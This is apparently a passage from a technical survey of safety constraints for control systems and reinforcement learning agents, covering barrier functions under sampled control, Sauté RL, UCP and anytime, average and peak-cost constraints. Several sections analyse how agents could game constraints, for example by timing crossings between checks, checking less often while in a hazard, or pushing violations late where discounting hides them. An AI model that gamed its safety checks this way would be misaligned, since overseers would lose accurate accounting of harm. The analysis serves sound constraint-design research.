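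Theory predicts this for an exact optimiser. Dropping the constraints between nodes leaves every previously permitted plan available and adds new ones, so the best achievable result cannot get worse. The optimiser had a complete model of the vehicle and could choose the whole path at once, whereas a learning agent would have to find the same gap by trial and error.

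## Keeping a system safe between checks

The car that measured 10.01 metres to the wall and drove on at full speed crashed because its rule did not allow for the metre it would cover before the next measurement. Control engineers have several ways to build in a margin for this. Most start from a barrier function h, a function of the state that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall.

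If a controller could update its action continuously, it could stay safe by limiting how fast h falls. Writing ḣ for the rate of change of h, the barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that most designers choose α(h) = kh for some positive constant k. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^{−kt}, which never reaches zero. The condition is the same at every moment, so it doesn't loosen over time as a discounted budget does.

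A safety filter applies this condition to a controller that may be unsafe, such as a learned policy. At each check, the filter finds the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the controller proposed. For many systems the condition is linear in the action, so this search is fast.

### Why the condition fails between checks

A digital controller can enforce the condition only when it measures the state, so the system can become unsafe between measurements. Suppose a cart can set its speed instantly and must stop before the edge of the pedestrian lane. The condition limits its speed to k times its distance from the edge, so with k = 12 per second it may drive at 6 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. With continuous updates, it would slow down all the way to the edge. If it instead holds that speed for the 0.1 seconds between measurements, it travels 0.6 metres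 and ends up 10 centimetres inside the lane. Keeping k at or below 1/Δ, where Δ is the time between measurements, prevents this. In this example, the limit is 10 per second.

The other problem is that ḣ can change while the action stays the same. Suppose the cart has to stay inside a circle of radius 5 metres. At the edge, driving along the tangent gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition for any k. But the cart drives in a straight line while the edge curves away, so after 0.1 seconds at 3 metres per second the cart is 9 millimetres outside.

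### Adding a margin

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, solve both problems by making the condition stricter at each check. Let M be the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall while the controller holds an action, and let ρ be a fraction between 0 and 1. At check k, the action must satisfy

ḣ(t_k) ≥ −(ρ/Δ) h(t_k) + ½MΔ.

To see why this is enough, consider any time τ between 0 and Δ after the check. Since ḣ falls at a rate of at most M,

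h(t_k + τ) ≥ h(t_k) + τḣ(t_k) − ½Mτ² ≥ (1 − ρτ/Δ) h(t_k) + ½Mτ(Δ − τ).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the system stays safe until the next check, where the same argument applies again.

For the cart in the circle, we can use h = (25 − r²)/10, where r is the cart's distance from the centre. Near the edge, h is close to the cart's distance from the edge. At 3 metres per second, M = 3²/5 = 1.8. With Δ = 0.1, the margin ½MΔ is 0.09, so a cart at the edge must move inward at 9 centimetres per second or more. With ρ = 1, the cart may drive parallel to the edge only if it is at least 9 millimetres inside.

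Earlier margins were much larger. They multiplied the farthest the state could move in one period by the largest possible rate of change in the condition's terms. For this cart, such a margin rules out driving parallel to the edge within about 30 centimetres of it, for any linear α.

Breeden and colleagues compared four margins for a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows the width of the band around the obstacle that each margin can make inaccessible to the robot, even with the best α.

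| How the margin bounds changes between checks | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bound from earlier work | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Top speed times sharpest change | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest error over all reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Bound M on how fast ḣ falls | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

Checking ten times as often makes the last margin a hundred times narrower, but the two above it only ten times narrower. Because of this difference, the robot drove through a corridor 0.3 units wide with the last margin but stopped at the entrance with the best of the others.

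The guarantee requires an accurate model, a valid bound M, and an action that satisfies the stricter condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that such an action always exists if the controller can raise h strongly enough and the period is short enough.

### When the action works through acceleration

Braking doesn't change the car's speed instantly. At the moment of a check, ḣ is therefore the same whatever the car does, and the condition can't guide its choice. The usual solution is to build a second barrier from the first. If D is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, let

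ψ = kD − v.

As long as ψ stays non-negative, the original condition holds for D, and braking directly affects the rate of change of ψ. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a margin to the last barrier in such a chain:

ψ̇(t_k) ≥ (ψ_min − ψ(t_k))/Δ + ½MΔ.

Here ψ_min is the lowest value that the continuous-time condition would allow at the next check, and M now bounds how fast ψ̇ can change. This guarantees that ψ is non-negative at the next check. ψ also stays non-negative until then, because its lower bound is concave and so lies above the straight line between its endpoints.

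For k = 0.5, a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stay at least 20 metres from the wall. At that distance it needs to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the most it can do. With Δ = 0.1, the margin raises the required braking to 5.125, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Lowering k to about 0.488 brings the required braking back within the limit but increases the minimum distance to 20.5 metres, so sampling adds half a metre. The simple barrier itself adds 10 metres, since the car could stop in 10 metres under full braking.

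Several stricter constraints can also conflict, leaving no action that satisfies them all. Liu, Xiao and Belta add an adjustable slack term to each constraint to make this less likely. In their simulations, this method kept a wheeled robot safe in cases where a standard chain of barriers failed. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends error bounds of this kind to groups of cooperating agents whose safety depends on a matrix having no negative eigenvalues.

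### Comparing one check with the next

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives. Their controller predicts h at the next check and compares it with h now. In its linear form, the zero-order condition is

h(t_{k+1}) − h(t_k) ≥ −ρh(t_k) + δ,

where δ is a buffer. If h is non-negative now, it will be at least δ at the next check.

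Let B be the fastest rate at which the state can change, and G the most that h can change per unit of change in the state. The theorem requires δ ≥ GBΔ. A system that starts safe and satisfies the condition at every check is then safe at all times. Within one period, h can change by at most GBΔ, which is no more than δ, so if h is at least δ at the end of the period, it can't have been negative earlier in that period. If the system starts outside the safe region, h rises by at least δ per period until the system is back inside.

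The zero-order condition doesn't need a second barrier for the car, because braking affects where the car will be at the next check. It also covers constraints that depend on the action, such as a limit on how sharply a vehicle may turn at a given speed.

However, the buffer can rule out safe positions. If the car stands still, h doesn't change, so the condition requires h ≥ δ/ρ. At a top speed of 10 metres per second and Δ = 0.1, δ has to be at least 1 metre. A large ρ would let the car approach the wall fast and then require a sudden stop, which its brakes are too weak to make, so ρ can be only about 0.05. The car is then never allowed to stop within 20 metres of the wall.

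A tighter bound on the motion between checks would avoid most of this loss. The previous section showed that a car within its limit at two consecutive checks can exceed it between them by at most aΔ²/8, about 6 millimetres for this car. If the car also starts at least 6 millimetres inside its limit, a buffer of that size is enough, and the car can stop about 12 centimetres from the wall.

In one simulation, Tan and colleagues used a buffer of δ = 0.01 with checks Δ = 0.1 apart. An object started at position 0 with a speed of 2 and had to stay below position 10. It did, but their theorem doesn't cover this run, because the starting speed alone requires a buffer of at least 0.2. The acceleration limit of 10 explains the result better, because it allows an excursion of at most 0.0125 between checks. With a buffer of 0.01, the object could therefore exceed the position limit by no more than 0.0025.

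The other simulation involved a vehicle on uneven ground that could roll over if it turned too fast. The vehicle rolled over with its path-following controller alone but stayed upright when a zero-order safety filter was added.

Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, note that nobody had tested zero-order barriers on physical hardware or adapted them to model errors. They did both with a prototype crane on a platform that imitated a ship's motion. The crane had to lower a cylinder into a tight receptacle without hitting the deck. Their version of the barrier adds a term for disturbances. The term's size is adjusted during operation by simulating random perturbations of the current state, because a fixed term large enough for the roughest moments would restrict the crane needlessly at all other times.

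### Accepting a small excursion

A designer may decide that leaving the safe region by a few millimetres doesn't matter. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2022) defines practical safety for this case. The definition requires that for any distance R, however small, and any sufficiently short control period, there is a region that contains the safe region and extends at most R beyond it. A state that starts in this region must be inside it at every later check.

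This definition does not cover the time between checks, and Taylor and colleagues defend that choice. Guarantees for all times usually depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, and overestimating them makes a controller very cautious. Sampling faster makes it less cautious but can set off vibrations that are missing from the model. They add that at high sampling rates, violations between checks can be inconsequential and may be undetectable.

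Simulations of single and double pendulums used control periods from 0.01 to 0.5 seconds and hundreds of starting states. Once the period was short enough, shortening it further reduced the largest distance from the safe region.

Bahati and colleagues extend practical safety to all times. Suppose α(h) = kh and the designer accepts values of h down to −d. The state then stays within this larger region if

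Δ ≤ kd/(LλB),

where L is how sharply the controller's action changes with the state, λ is how strongly the action affects ḣ, and B is again the fastest rate of change of the state. By this formula, halving the permitted excursion requires twice as many checks.

They also describe how to avoid the excursion by adding a push to the controller's usual action, in the direction that raises h fastest. With a strong enough push and a short enough sampling period, the system stays in the original safe region. This works only if the action can affect ḣ everywhere on the boundary. A stronger push can't make up for arbitrarily slow sampling, because its direction also goes out of date between checks. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that the constants needed to calculate a safe period are difficult to find in practice. In their cruise-control simulations, the adjusted controller still violated the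 distance limit at slow sampling rates.

### Planning around a backup

Every method so far works only if a suitable action exists at each check. Such an action always exists if h describes a control-invariant set, but these sets are hard to compute. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, use a backup controller instead. They treat a state as safe if the backup could take the system to a small, known safe set within a fixed time, without a violation on the way. For the car, the backup is full braking and the known safe set consists of the states where the car is standing still.

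Sampling changes this test in two ways. The simulated backup has to update and hold its actions as the real one would, and the test has to pass for every state the system could reach before the next check. A car at 10 metres per second could be 1 metre closer to the wall by then, so it has to brake unless it measures at least 11 metres from the wall. That is about half the distance the simple barrier required. If no action passes the test, the backup takes over.

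Simulating a whole set of states at once is difficult. Singletary and colleagues simplify this for systems in which nearby trajectories never drift apart under the same actions. The controller can then simulate one trajectory and surround it with a region of fixed size. Their test case, a two-wheeled balancing robot, met the condition on trajectories only after they added a feedback term.

In simulation, the robot had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. With the ordinary backup condition, it stayed within this limit at 40 updates per second, but not at 20 or when its actions took effect 30 milliseconds late. The version that accounts for sampling kept it safe. To handle a known delay, the controller uses its most recent actions to predict the state the robot will be in when the next action takes effect, which again requires an accurate model.

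### Checking the whole path

Testing every reachable state is cautious, because the system will follow only one path. Singletary and colleagues point out that testing only that path would improve performance. But the path depends on the action the filter is still choosing, so the constraint is no longer linear in the action and the search becomes harder.

Testing the path of an action a policy has already proposed is easier. If the cart moves in a straight line, a program can calculate whether the line crosses the forbidden strip, however narrow the strip is. On a curved path, the program can test a series of points and use the barrier function to decide how far apart they may be. If h is 0.6 metres and can fall by at most 3 metres per second, the next test point can be 0.2 seconds later, because no violation can happen before then. The points get closer and closer together near the boundary,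 so the program needs a small tolerance below which it rejects the path.

Trajectory optimisers can use a running total instead. They add a state y that starts at zero and grows whenever the system is unsafe:

ẏ = max(0, −h)².

If y is still zero at the end of an interval, h was never negative during it. Requiring y to be zero at every node therefore also keeps h from going negative between nodes. The optimiser in the previous section that satisfied its constraints throughout uses this method.

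In practice, the optimiser has to allow y to grow by a small tolerance ε in each interval. With no tolerance, the constraint has zero slope at every safe plan, and standard solvers need a slope to work with. Suppose the system is safe at both nodes and h changes by at most 10 metres per second. A violation with a peak depth of p adds at least 2p³/(3 × 10) to y, so

p ≤ (15ε)^{1/3}.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the violation could still be 2.5 centimetres deep. Because of the cube root, making the tolerance a thousand times smaller reduces this depth only tenfold. A computer also has to calculate y in small steps, so it could miss a very short violation between them.

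### Letting the margin set the next check

In event-triggered control, the controller holds its action until the barrier condition is about to fail, then computes a new one, so a system far from danger needs fewer updates. The designer doesn't need to know the constants that a fixed safe period depends on. However, the controller might have to update infinitely often within a finite time unless some minimum time always passes between updates. Bahati and colleagues prove that their adjusted controller guarantees such a minimum. In their cruise-control simulation, this method kept the car at a safe distance without a fixed, cautious sampling rate.

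However, something has to monitor the condition between updates. A digital monitor also takes samples, so a violation can still begin between two measurements. A faster monitor shortens the time between measurements but doesn't eliminate it.

In self-triggered control, the controller uses its model to calculate when it next needs to measure. A car heading towards a wall at 10 metres per second can stop in 10 metres, so at distance D from the wall it can wait (D − 10)/10 seconds before checking again. That is 9 seconds at 100 metres, half a second at 15 metres and zero at 10 metres. If the hardware needs at least 0.1 seconds between checks, the car has to start braking once it is closer than 11 metres. These waits are safe only if nothing else can get in the way, so with pedestrians around, the calculation has to include how fast they can move.

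When the time between checks varies and a constraint records one cost per check, an agent that can influence the timing could lower its recorded cost by staying in a hazard and checking less often. A discount factor applied once per check would also treat a gap of 9 seconds the same as a gap of 0.1 seconds. Integrating cost over time and discounting by elapsed time avoids both problems.

### What a learner can do without a model

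Model-free agents learn from recorded states, rewards and costs, without equations for how the system moves. They have no bounds M or B for calculating a margin, but designers can still make violations between checks easier to detect.

The simplest change is to record cost at every physics substep. If the simulator runs ten substeps of 10 milliseconds per decision, a cart at 3 metres per second moves 3 centimetres per substep, so it can't cross a strip 20 centimetres wide between checks. The designer can give the agent either the maximum or the integral of the cost over the substeps. If each unsafe substep has a cost of 1, the maximum is 1 for any decision during which the cart touches the strip. A crossing then has a total cost of 1 or 2, whereas a well-timed crossing could have a cost of 0 when cost was recorded only once per decision.

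An agent can still lower the integral by crossing the unsafe region faster, as it can with a cost per step. The integral also changes the budget's units from steps to seconds, so a budget of 25 unsafe steps of 0.1 seconds each becomes 2.5 seconds. On a physical robot, neither measure is possible unless the sensors run faster than the controller.

Varying the control period during training makes it harder for the agent to time a crossing. Suppose the period is random, between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, and the agent doesn't know it in advance. Its best option is to reach the near edge of the strip just as a check happens. At 3 metres per second, the next check then catches it with a probability of one in six. Because the agent can no longer be certain of avoiding detection, a budget of zero rules out such crossings. But a budget of 25 still allows about 150 of them, compared with about 37 under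 a fixed period with no deliberate timing, so the agent still has an incentive to time its crossings.

Designers can also penalise proximity by starting the cost some distance before the hazard. To catch every crossing, the penalised zone must be at least as wide as the distance the cart covers in one period. With Δ = 0.1, this means adding 5 centimetres on each side of the strip at 3 metres per second, and 40 centimetres at 10 metres per second. Choosing the width therefore requires knowing the cart's top speed, which is already a small part of a model. If the cost is the same throughout the zone, the agent also has no reason to prefer a near miss to a real crossing.

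None of these changes guarantees safety. Substeps are still samples, so a short contact can fall between them. Training covers only the states the agent visits, not every state in the safe region as the proofs above do. A budget above zero still permits violations, even if they are all recorded accurately.

If a fast simulator is available while the agent acts, it can replace the missing equations. Tan and colleagues suggest simulating many candidate actions in parallel and choosing, from those that satisfy the zero-order condition, the one closest to the proposed action. They report that this performed about as well on the rollover task as their equation-based filter. But the simulator's predictions can be wrong, so to keep the guarantee, the designer has to add a bound on their error to the buffer δ. Tan and colleagues give the form of such a bound for numerical integration of known equations,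 where the error shrinks rapidly as the control period gets shorter. If the simulator gets friction or contact wrong, a shorter period won't necessarily make its predictions accurate enough.

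## Constraints that count every step

Measuring cost more often gives a constraint better data, but a discounted budget still gives late costs little weight. The simplest alternative is an undiscounted budget,

E_π[ Σ_{t<T} c_t ] ≤ d,

which weights every step equally. With d = 25 and a cost of 1 per violation, an agent can average at most 25 violations per episode, whenever they occur. If reward is still discounted, the agent has a reason to violate early, because early reward is worth more and the cost is the same at every step. That changes when the harm happens but not how much of it the budget allows.

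Like the discounted budget, this constraint limits only an average. It also needs episodes that end, because a cart that runs forever with a budget of 25 could cross the pedestrian lane only 25 times in total, on average.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

If the budget has to hold on every run, the agent needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove this in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an example that also works for the delivery cart. Suppose the budget is 1, and on half of the cart's trips a pedestrian steps in front of it and causes an unavoidable cost of 1. Later in every trip, the cart can take a shortcut with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1.

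A cart that records its costs takes the shortcut only on trips without an incident. It earns an average reward of 5 and never exceeds the budget. A cart without this record can't distinguish trips with an incident from trips without one, so it must never take the shortcut and earns no reward. If the budget applied only on average, the cart without a record could take the shortcut at random on half of its trips. It would also earn an average of 5, but a quarter of its trips would have a cost of 2.

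Sauté RL (Sootla et al.) supplies this memory by changing the environment instead of the learning algorithm. A wrapper around the simulator adds the remaining budget z_t to the agent's observation and updates it by z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c. The wrapper passes on the normal reward while z_t ≥ 0 and replaces it with a penalty of −n once z_t < 0.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite value stays within budget with probability 1. Computation requires a finite penalty n, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as n grows.

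The theory behind Sauté RL assumes a cost discount factor γ_c below 1, but every experiment in the paper runs Sauté RL with γ_c = 1. The unspent budget then updates as z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t and no longer grows. The code also divides the budget by d so that it starts at 1, and the paper describes the result as always lying between 0 and 1. The upper limit holds only because γ_c = 1.

A finite penalty can still allow violations. Suppose n = 200, a risky action earns 1 extra unit of reward, and the agent ignores the reward it would lose after overspending. With ten steps left, overspending has a total penalty of about 2,000, so the action is worthwhile if its chance of exceeding the budget is below 0.05%. With one step left, the threshold is 0.5%. As Sootla and colleagues write the formula, the penalty depends on the budget before the step, so an agent could overspend on the last step of an episode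 without penalty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* bases the same penalty on the budget after the step, so overspending on the last step is penalized too.

Discounting the reward can also weaken the constraint. With γ_r = 0.99 and n = 200 in an endless task, overspending at step t has a discounted penalty of 20,000 × 0.99^t, which falls below 1 at step 986. An agent would therefore accept 1 unit of reward now for an action that makes it certain to overspend 986 steps later. A larger n lengthens this delay, but only an infinite penalty removes the problem in an endless task.

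### How Sauté RL performed

In the first experiment, an agent had to swing up a pendulum, with a cost for moving through an unsafe range of angles and a cost budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues added their wrapper to three standard algorithms and trained each with five random seeds. In tests over 100 trajectories, all the wrapped algorithms stayed within budget every time. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on some trajectories, as did constrained policy optimization (CPO). No finite test can establish that the wrapped policies are safe with probability 1, which is how Sootla and colleagues describe them. Even 500 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

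An average constraint can fail even without any randomness in the environment. In a task with two linked pendulums, the agents with average constraints learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their mean cost met the budget, but the costs of individual runs varied widely. The wrapped agent performed best overall.

When the remaining budget was removed from the agent's input in this task, the agent left much of its budget unused and earned less, like the cart that must never take the shortcut. Removing it did little harm in the single-pendulum task, because all test runs began near the same position and so had similar budgets left at the same step.

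Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but some such runs appeared again at n = 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the task's ordinary costs per step were between 0 and 1.

In Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, the budget was 20. The wrapped agent exceeded it in a few runs, while the agents with average constraints did so regularly. In most runs the wrapped agent earned as much reward as the Lagrangian method, but in a few it earned much less, which lowered its mean. The comparison somewhat favours Sauté RL, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at the average cost of an unconstrained agent. An agent can meet such a budget on average while exceeding it in many runs.

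Later results on harder tasks were worse. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* tests PPOSaute, which combines the wrapper with the algorithm PPO, on 16 Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. With a budget of 25, PPOSaute's mean cost was above the budget on six tasks and reached 40 on one. With a budget of 5, it was above the budget on all 16. The mean can exceed the budget only if many runs exceed it or a few exceed it by a lot, so the guarantee for the ideal problem did not hold for these trained agents.

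The flat penalty may be part of the reason. Once the agent has used up its budget, it receives −n per step however much more harm it does, so it has no incentive to limit the damage. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the agent may also learn little from its violations, because small and large excesses receive the same penalty.

### Discounting the future but not the past

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes an agent called UCP, for utility-constrained policies, that keeps reward and cost separate. Its "stock" starts at −b, where b is the budget, and rises by c_t at each step without discounting, so it is the remaining budget with the sign reversed. A critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost, and the agent uses it to estimate how far the total will go over budget. The constraint is

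E_π[ max(0, C − b) ] ≤ 0,

where C is the accumulated cost. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if the numbers are zero with probability 1, so the formula requires every run to stay within budget. Unlike the flat penalty of Sauté RL, it treats a large excess as worse than a small one.

The paper gives two reasons for leaving past costs undiscounted. Benchmarks score agents by undiscounted totals, so an undiscounted stock matches that measure. A discounted stock also inflates early costs over time, which gives the agent a much wider range of stocks to learn about.

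To test this choice, the paper also trained a version with a discounted stock. In that version, past and future costs add up to an ordinary discounted sum from step 0. The table shows the discounted version's mean undiscounted cost in five speed-limit tasks.

| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.5 | 36 | 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.7 | 92 | 130 |
| Hopper | 0.0 | 262 | 253 |
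| Swimmer | 0.0 | 71 | 108 |
| Walker2d | 0.4 | 249 | 274 |

Discounting would lead us to expect the jump between budgets of 0 and 5, because an unspent budget of 5 can grow and a budget of 0 can't. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1,000-step episode, a budget of 5 permits 702 violations if they all come at the end.

A policy that violates at a constant rate could commit only about 50 violations within this budget. Agents in Hopper and Walker2d averaged about five times as many. Either they concentrated their violations late in the episode, or they also exceeded the discounted budget. The totals don't show which, and they varied a lot between the five training runs. The 95% confidence interval for Walker2d at a budget of 5 is 249 ± 195. The wider range of stocks could also have made the constraint harder to learn.

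With an undiscounted stock, costs in most speed-limit tasks were close to the budget. The agents tended to run too fast at the start, use up their budget and then slow down. Few observations show when trained agents violate their constraints, and this one fits the incentive to violate early under an undiscounted budget.

UCP's critic still discounts future cost, with a factor of 0.99 in the speed-limit tasks (0.995 for Swimmer) and 0.999 in navigation. Suppose the cart has a budget of 25 and can enter a one-way aisle at step 0 that forces 30 violations from step 500 on. The correct discounted prediction at step 0 is 0.17 with a factor of 0.99 and 17.9 with a factor of 0.999. Both are under budget, so the cart may enter the aisle. By the time the predicted cost rises above 25, the cart can no longer leave. An undiscounted stock keeps past violations fully counted, but the critic can still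 underestimate future violations that the agent has already made inevitable. The agent's plan can also change midway, because a future cost gets more weight as it gets closer.

In CarGoal1, a navigation task, UCP had a mean cost of 11.0 with a budget of 25 and exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes. A version that limited only the mean had a mean cost of 24.4 and exceeded the budget in 36.4%. The stricter constraint barely reduced the return, from 34.0 to 33.3. On some harder tasks, however, UCP exceeded the budget in about a fifth of episodes, although its constraint formally allows none. The paper also leaves open whether any principled reason, beyond better results, favors an undiscounted stock.

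A single policy trained with UCP or Sauté RL can handle several budgets, because the budget is the starting value of an input. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent with random budgets from 5 to 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

### Staying within budget at every moment

McMahan and Zhu study the exact version of a budget that must hold on every run. An anytime constraint requires

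P_π( Σ_{t≤k} c_t ≤ d for every step k ) = 1.

If costs are never negative, the running total can't fall, so this is the same as requiring the final total to be within budget on every run. The two requirements differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels. A car that would have enough fuel on average, or by the end of the trip, can still run out on the way.

An anytime constraint gives late violations their full weight and doesn't let good runs offset bad ones. But finding the best policy can be very hard, because the problem contains the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose a cart passes three shortcuts, which it can take or skip:

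| Shortcut | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

The budget is 10. The first shortcut has the most reward per unit of cost, but taking it leaves a budget of 4, too little for either of the others, so the total reward is 7. The best choice is to skip it and take the other two, for a reward of 10. An agent with an expected budget can get a higher average reward by randomising. It always takes the first shortcut and takes the second with a probability of 0.8, for an average cost of 10 and an average reward of 11. An agent under an anytime constraint gains nothing from randomising.

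When shortcuts differ in size, each additional one doubles the number of combinations. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. In their proof, the agent gets a list of numbers and must add each one to either of two costs, each with a budget of half the total. The agent can meet both budgets only if it can split the list into two groups with equal sums.

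The difficulty comes from the number of cost totals the agent might reach. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm adds the running total to the state and removes every action that could push it over the budget. If every violation has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25, there are only 26 possible totals, so the enlarged problem has at most 26 times as many states. The hardness result therefore matters when costs are finely graded, such as energy use or the force of an impact, but is not a serious obstacle for benchmarks that count violations.

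For those cases, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the total rounding error is at most ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to ε. For a budget of 25, 1,000 steps and ε = 1, the algorithm has to track about 25,000 totals.

Running the same algorithm with a budget of d − ε keeps the true cost within d, but it can lose a lot of reward. In the shortcut example, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.9 rules out taking the second and third shortcuts together, so the best reward drops from 10 to 7.

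McMahan and Zhu tested their algorithms on random knapsack problems. The exact algorithm took about a minute on problems with 15 steps. The approximation, which was allowed a 10% overrun, solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. In problems with up to 50 steps, the strict version earned almost as much as the version that could overrun, so large losses like the one in the shortcut example seem to be uncommon in random problems.

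Like a sample-path constraint, an anytime constraint can be impossible to satisfy, for example if every action has a one-in-a-million chance of a cost larger than the budget. The method, like Sauté RL, constrains the finished policy but not the agent's behavior during training. McMahan and Zhu list learning without violations as an open question.

### Limiting the average cost per step

A process that never ends needs a rate instead of a total. The average-cost constraint is

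lim_{T→∞} (1/T) E_π[ Σ_{t<T} c_t ] ≤ d̄,

where d̄ is the permitted cost per step. An agent that violates at every step from step 418 onwards has an average cost of 1, so this constraint rules out the late violations that a discounted budget of 1.5 allows.

If the designer has a model of the process, a linear program can find the best policy. The program's unknowns are the long-run fractions of time the agent spends on each action in each state. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these fractions, so the cost constraint is a linear inequality.

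Suppose the delivery cart runs forever and chooses between two routes on every trip. The long route takes ten steps. The short one takes five but crosses the pedestrian lane once. Each trip earns a reward of 1, and the limit is d̄ = 0.025 crossings per step. If the cart spends a fraction x of its time on the short route, it makes x/5 crossings and (1 − x)/10 + x/5 trips per step. The largest x the limit permits is 0.125. At that value, the cart makes 112.5 trips per 1,000 steps, compared with 100 if it always takes the long route. About 22% of its trips use the short route.

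A learner without a model can use a Lagrange multiplier instead. In this example, a multiplier of 0.5 makes the two routes equally good, and the cart has to mix them in the right proportion. Just below 0.5 the cart always takes the short route, and just above 0.5 it never does, so a simple learner may keep switching between the two routes.

The cost critic also needs a different equation. Writing c̄ for the policy's average cost per step, the critic learns

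V(s) = E_π[ c(s, a) − c̄ + V(s′) ],

which measures how much more cost the policy will incur from state s than it would at its average rate. No discount factor appears, so distant consequences keep their weight. But without a discount, the usual proof of convergence fails, and the algorithm has to estimate c̄ at the same time as V.

A long-run average is a weak constraint because no finite amount of harm affects it. If the cart took the short route on every trip for its first million steps, it would cross the lane 200,000 times. If it then followed the optimal mix forever, its long-run average would still be 0.025. McMahan and Zhu similarly note that the time-average cost is always 0 in their finite and discounted problems. An average constraint therefore can't enforce a budget there.

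An agent that maximises average reward gains nothing from an initial burst of violations, because the extra reward disappears in the average along with the cost. An agent that maximises discounted reward does gain, and if it can earn a reward of 1 by violating at each step, a longer burst is always better. The constraint permits every finite burst but not an endless one, so no best policy exists. Combining an average-cost constraint with discounted reward thus replaces the loophole for late violations with one for early violations. A limit on the cost of every window of, for example, 1,000 steps would rule out such bursts.

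### Limiting the worst step

For some harms, the most severe moment matters more than the total. A peak-cost constraint requires

max_t c_t ≤ b

along every trajectory the policy could produce. A reachability constraint is the same idea applied to states: the agent must never reach an unsafe one. A violation then counts the same at step 0 and step 1,000, and a long safe stretch can't compensate for it.

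A limit on the cost at each step doesn't account for how often a costly event happens. If every lane crossing has a cost of 1, a limit below 1 forbids all crossings, while a limit of 1 permits any number. If costs vary in size, an agent can incur a cost just under the limit at every step.

To train an agent under a peak constraint, the critic must predict the worst future cost instead of the sum. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a recursion that earlier work introduced. For a policy that doesn't randomise, it is

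V(s) = (1 − γ_c) c(s) + γ_c max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }.

With γ_c = 1, the critic predicts the larger of the current cost and the expected worst future cost. The discount factor is included because a value below 1 makes the learning update a contraction.

Discounting also makes late violations look mild. Suppose every step has zero cost until a violation that is sure to happen and has a cost of 1. V is 1 at the violation and γ_c^k at k steps before it. With γ_c = 0.99 and a limit of b = 0.1, a policy passes the test at the start if its first violation is at least 230 steps away. It can then violate the constraint at every later step and still pass, because repeated violations don't raise the maximum.

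A limit of zero doesn't necessarily help. Many reachability methods give safe states a negative cost, such as minus the distance to the nearest hazard, and treat any value above zero as unsafe. If the cost is −1 at every safe step and +1 at the violation, the value k steps earlier is 2γ_c^k − 1. With γ_c = 0.99, this is negative once k reaches 69, so a policy that is certain to cause harm 69 steps later counts as safe. Discounting weakens the constraint more here than in a sum of non-negative costs, because the negative costs of the safe steps can cancel out the positive cost of the violation.

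Applying the constraint at every visited state largely removes this problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define their constraint at the initial states, but their algorithm uses the largest predicted value over all states in its recorded trajectories. A violation has a value of 1 at the step where it occurs, however late that is, and the algorithm then switches from improving reward to reducing cost. However, an early action that makes a distant violation inevitable still receives a weak signal. For episodes of fixed length, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that γ_c can be 1.

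The recursion also averages over random outcomes, since it uses the expected value of the next state. If the next step has a 10% chance of a violation with a cost of 1, the predicted peak is at most 0.1, although the actual peak will be either 0 or 1. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that their version matches the true peak constraint only in the deterministic case.

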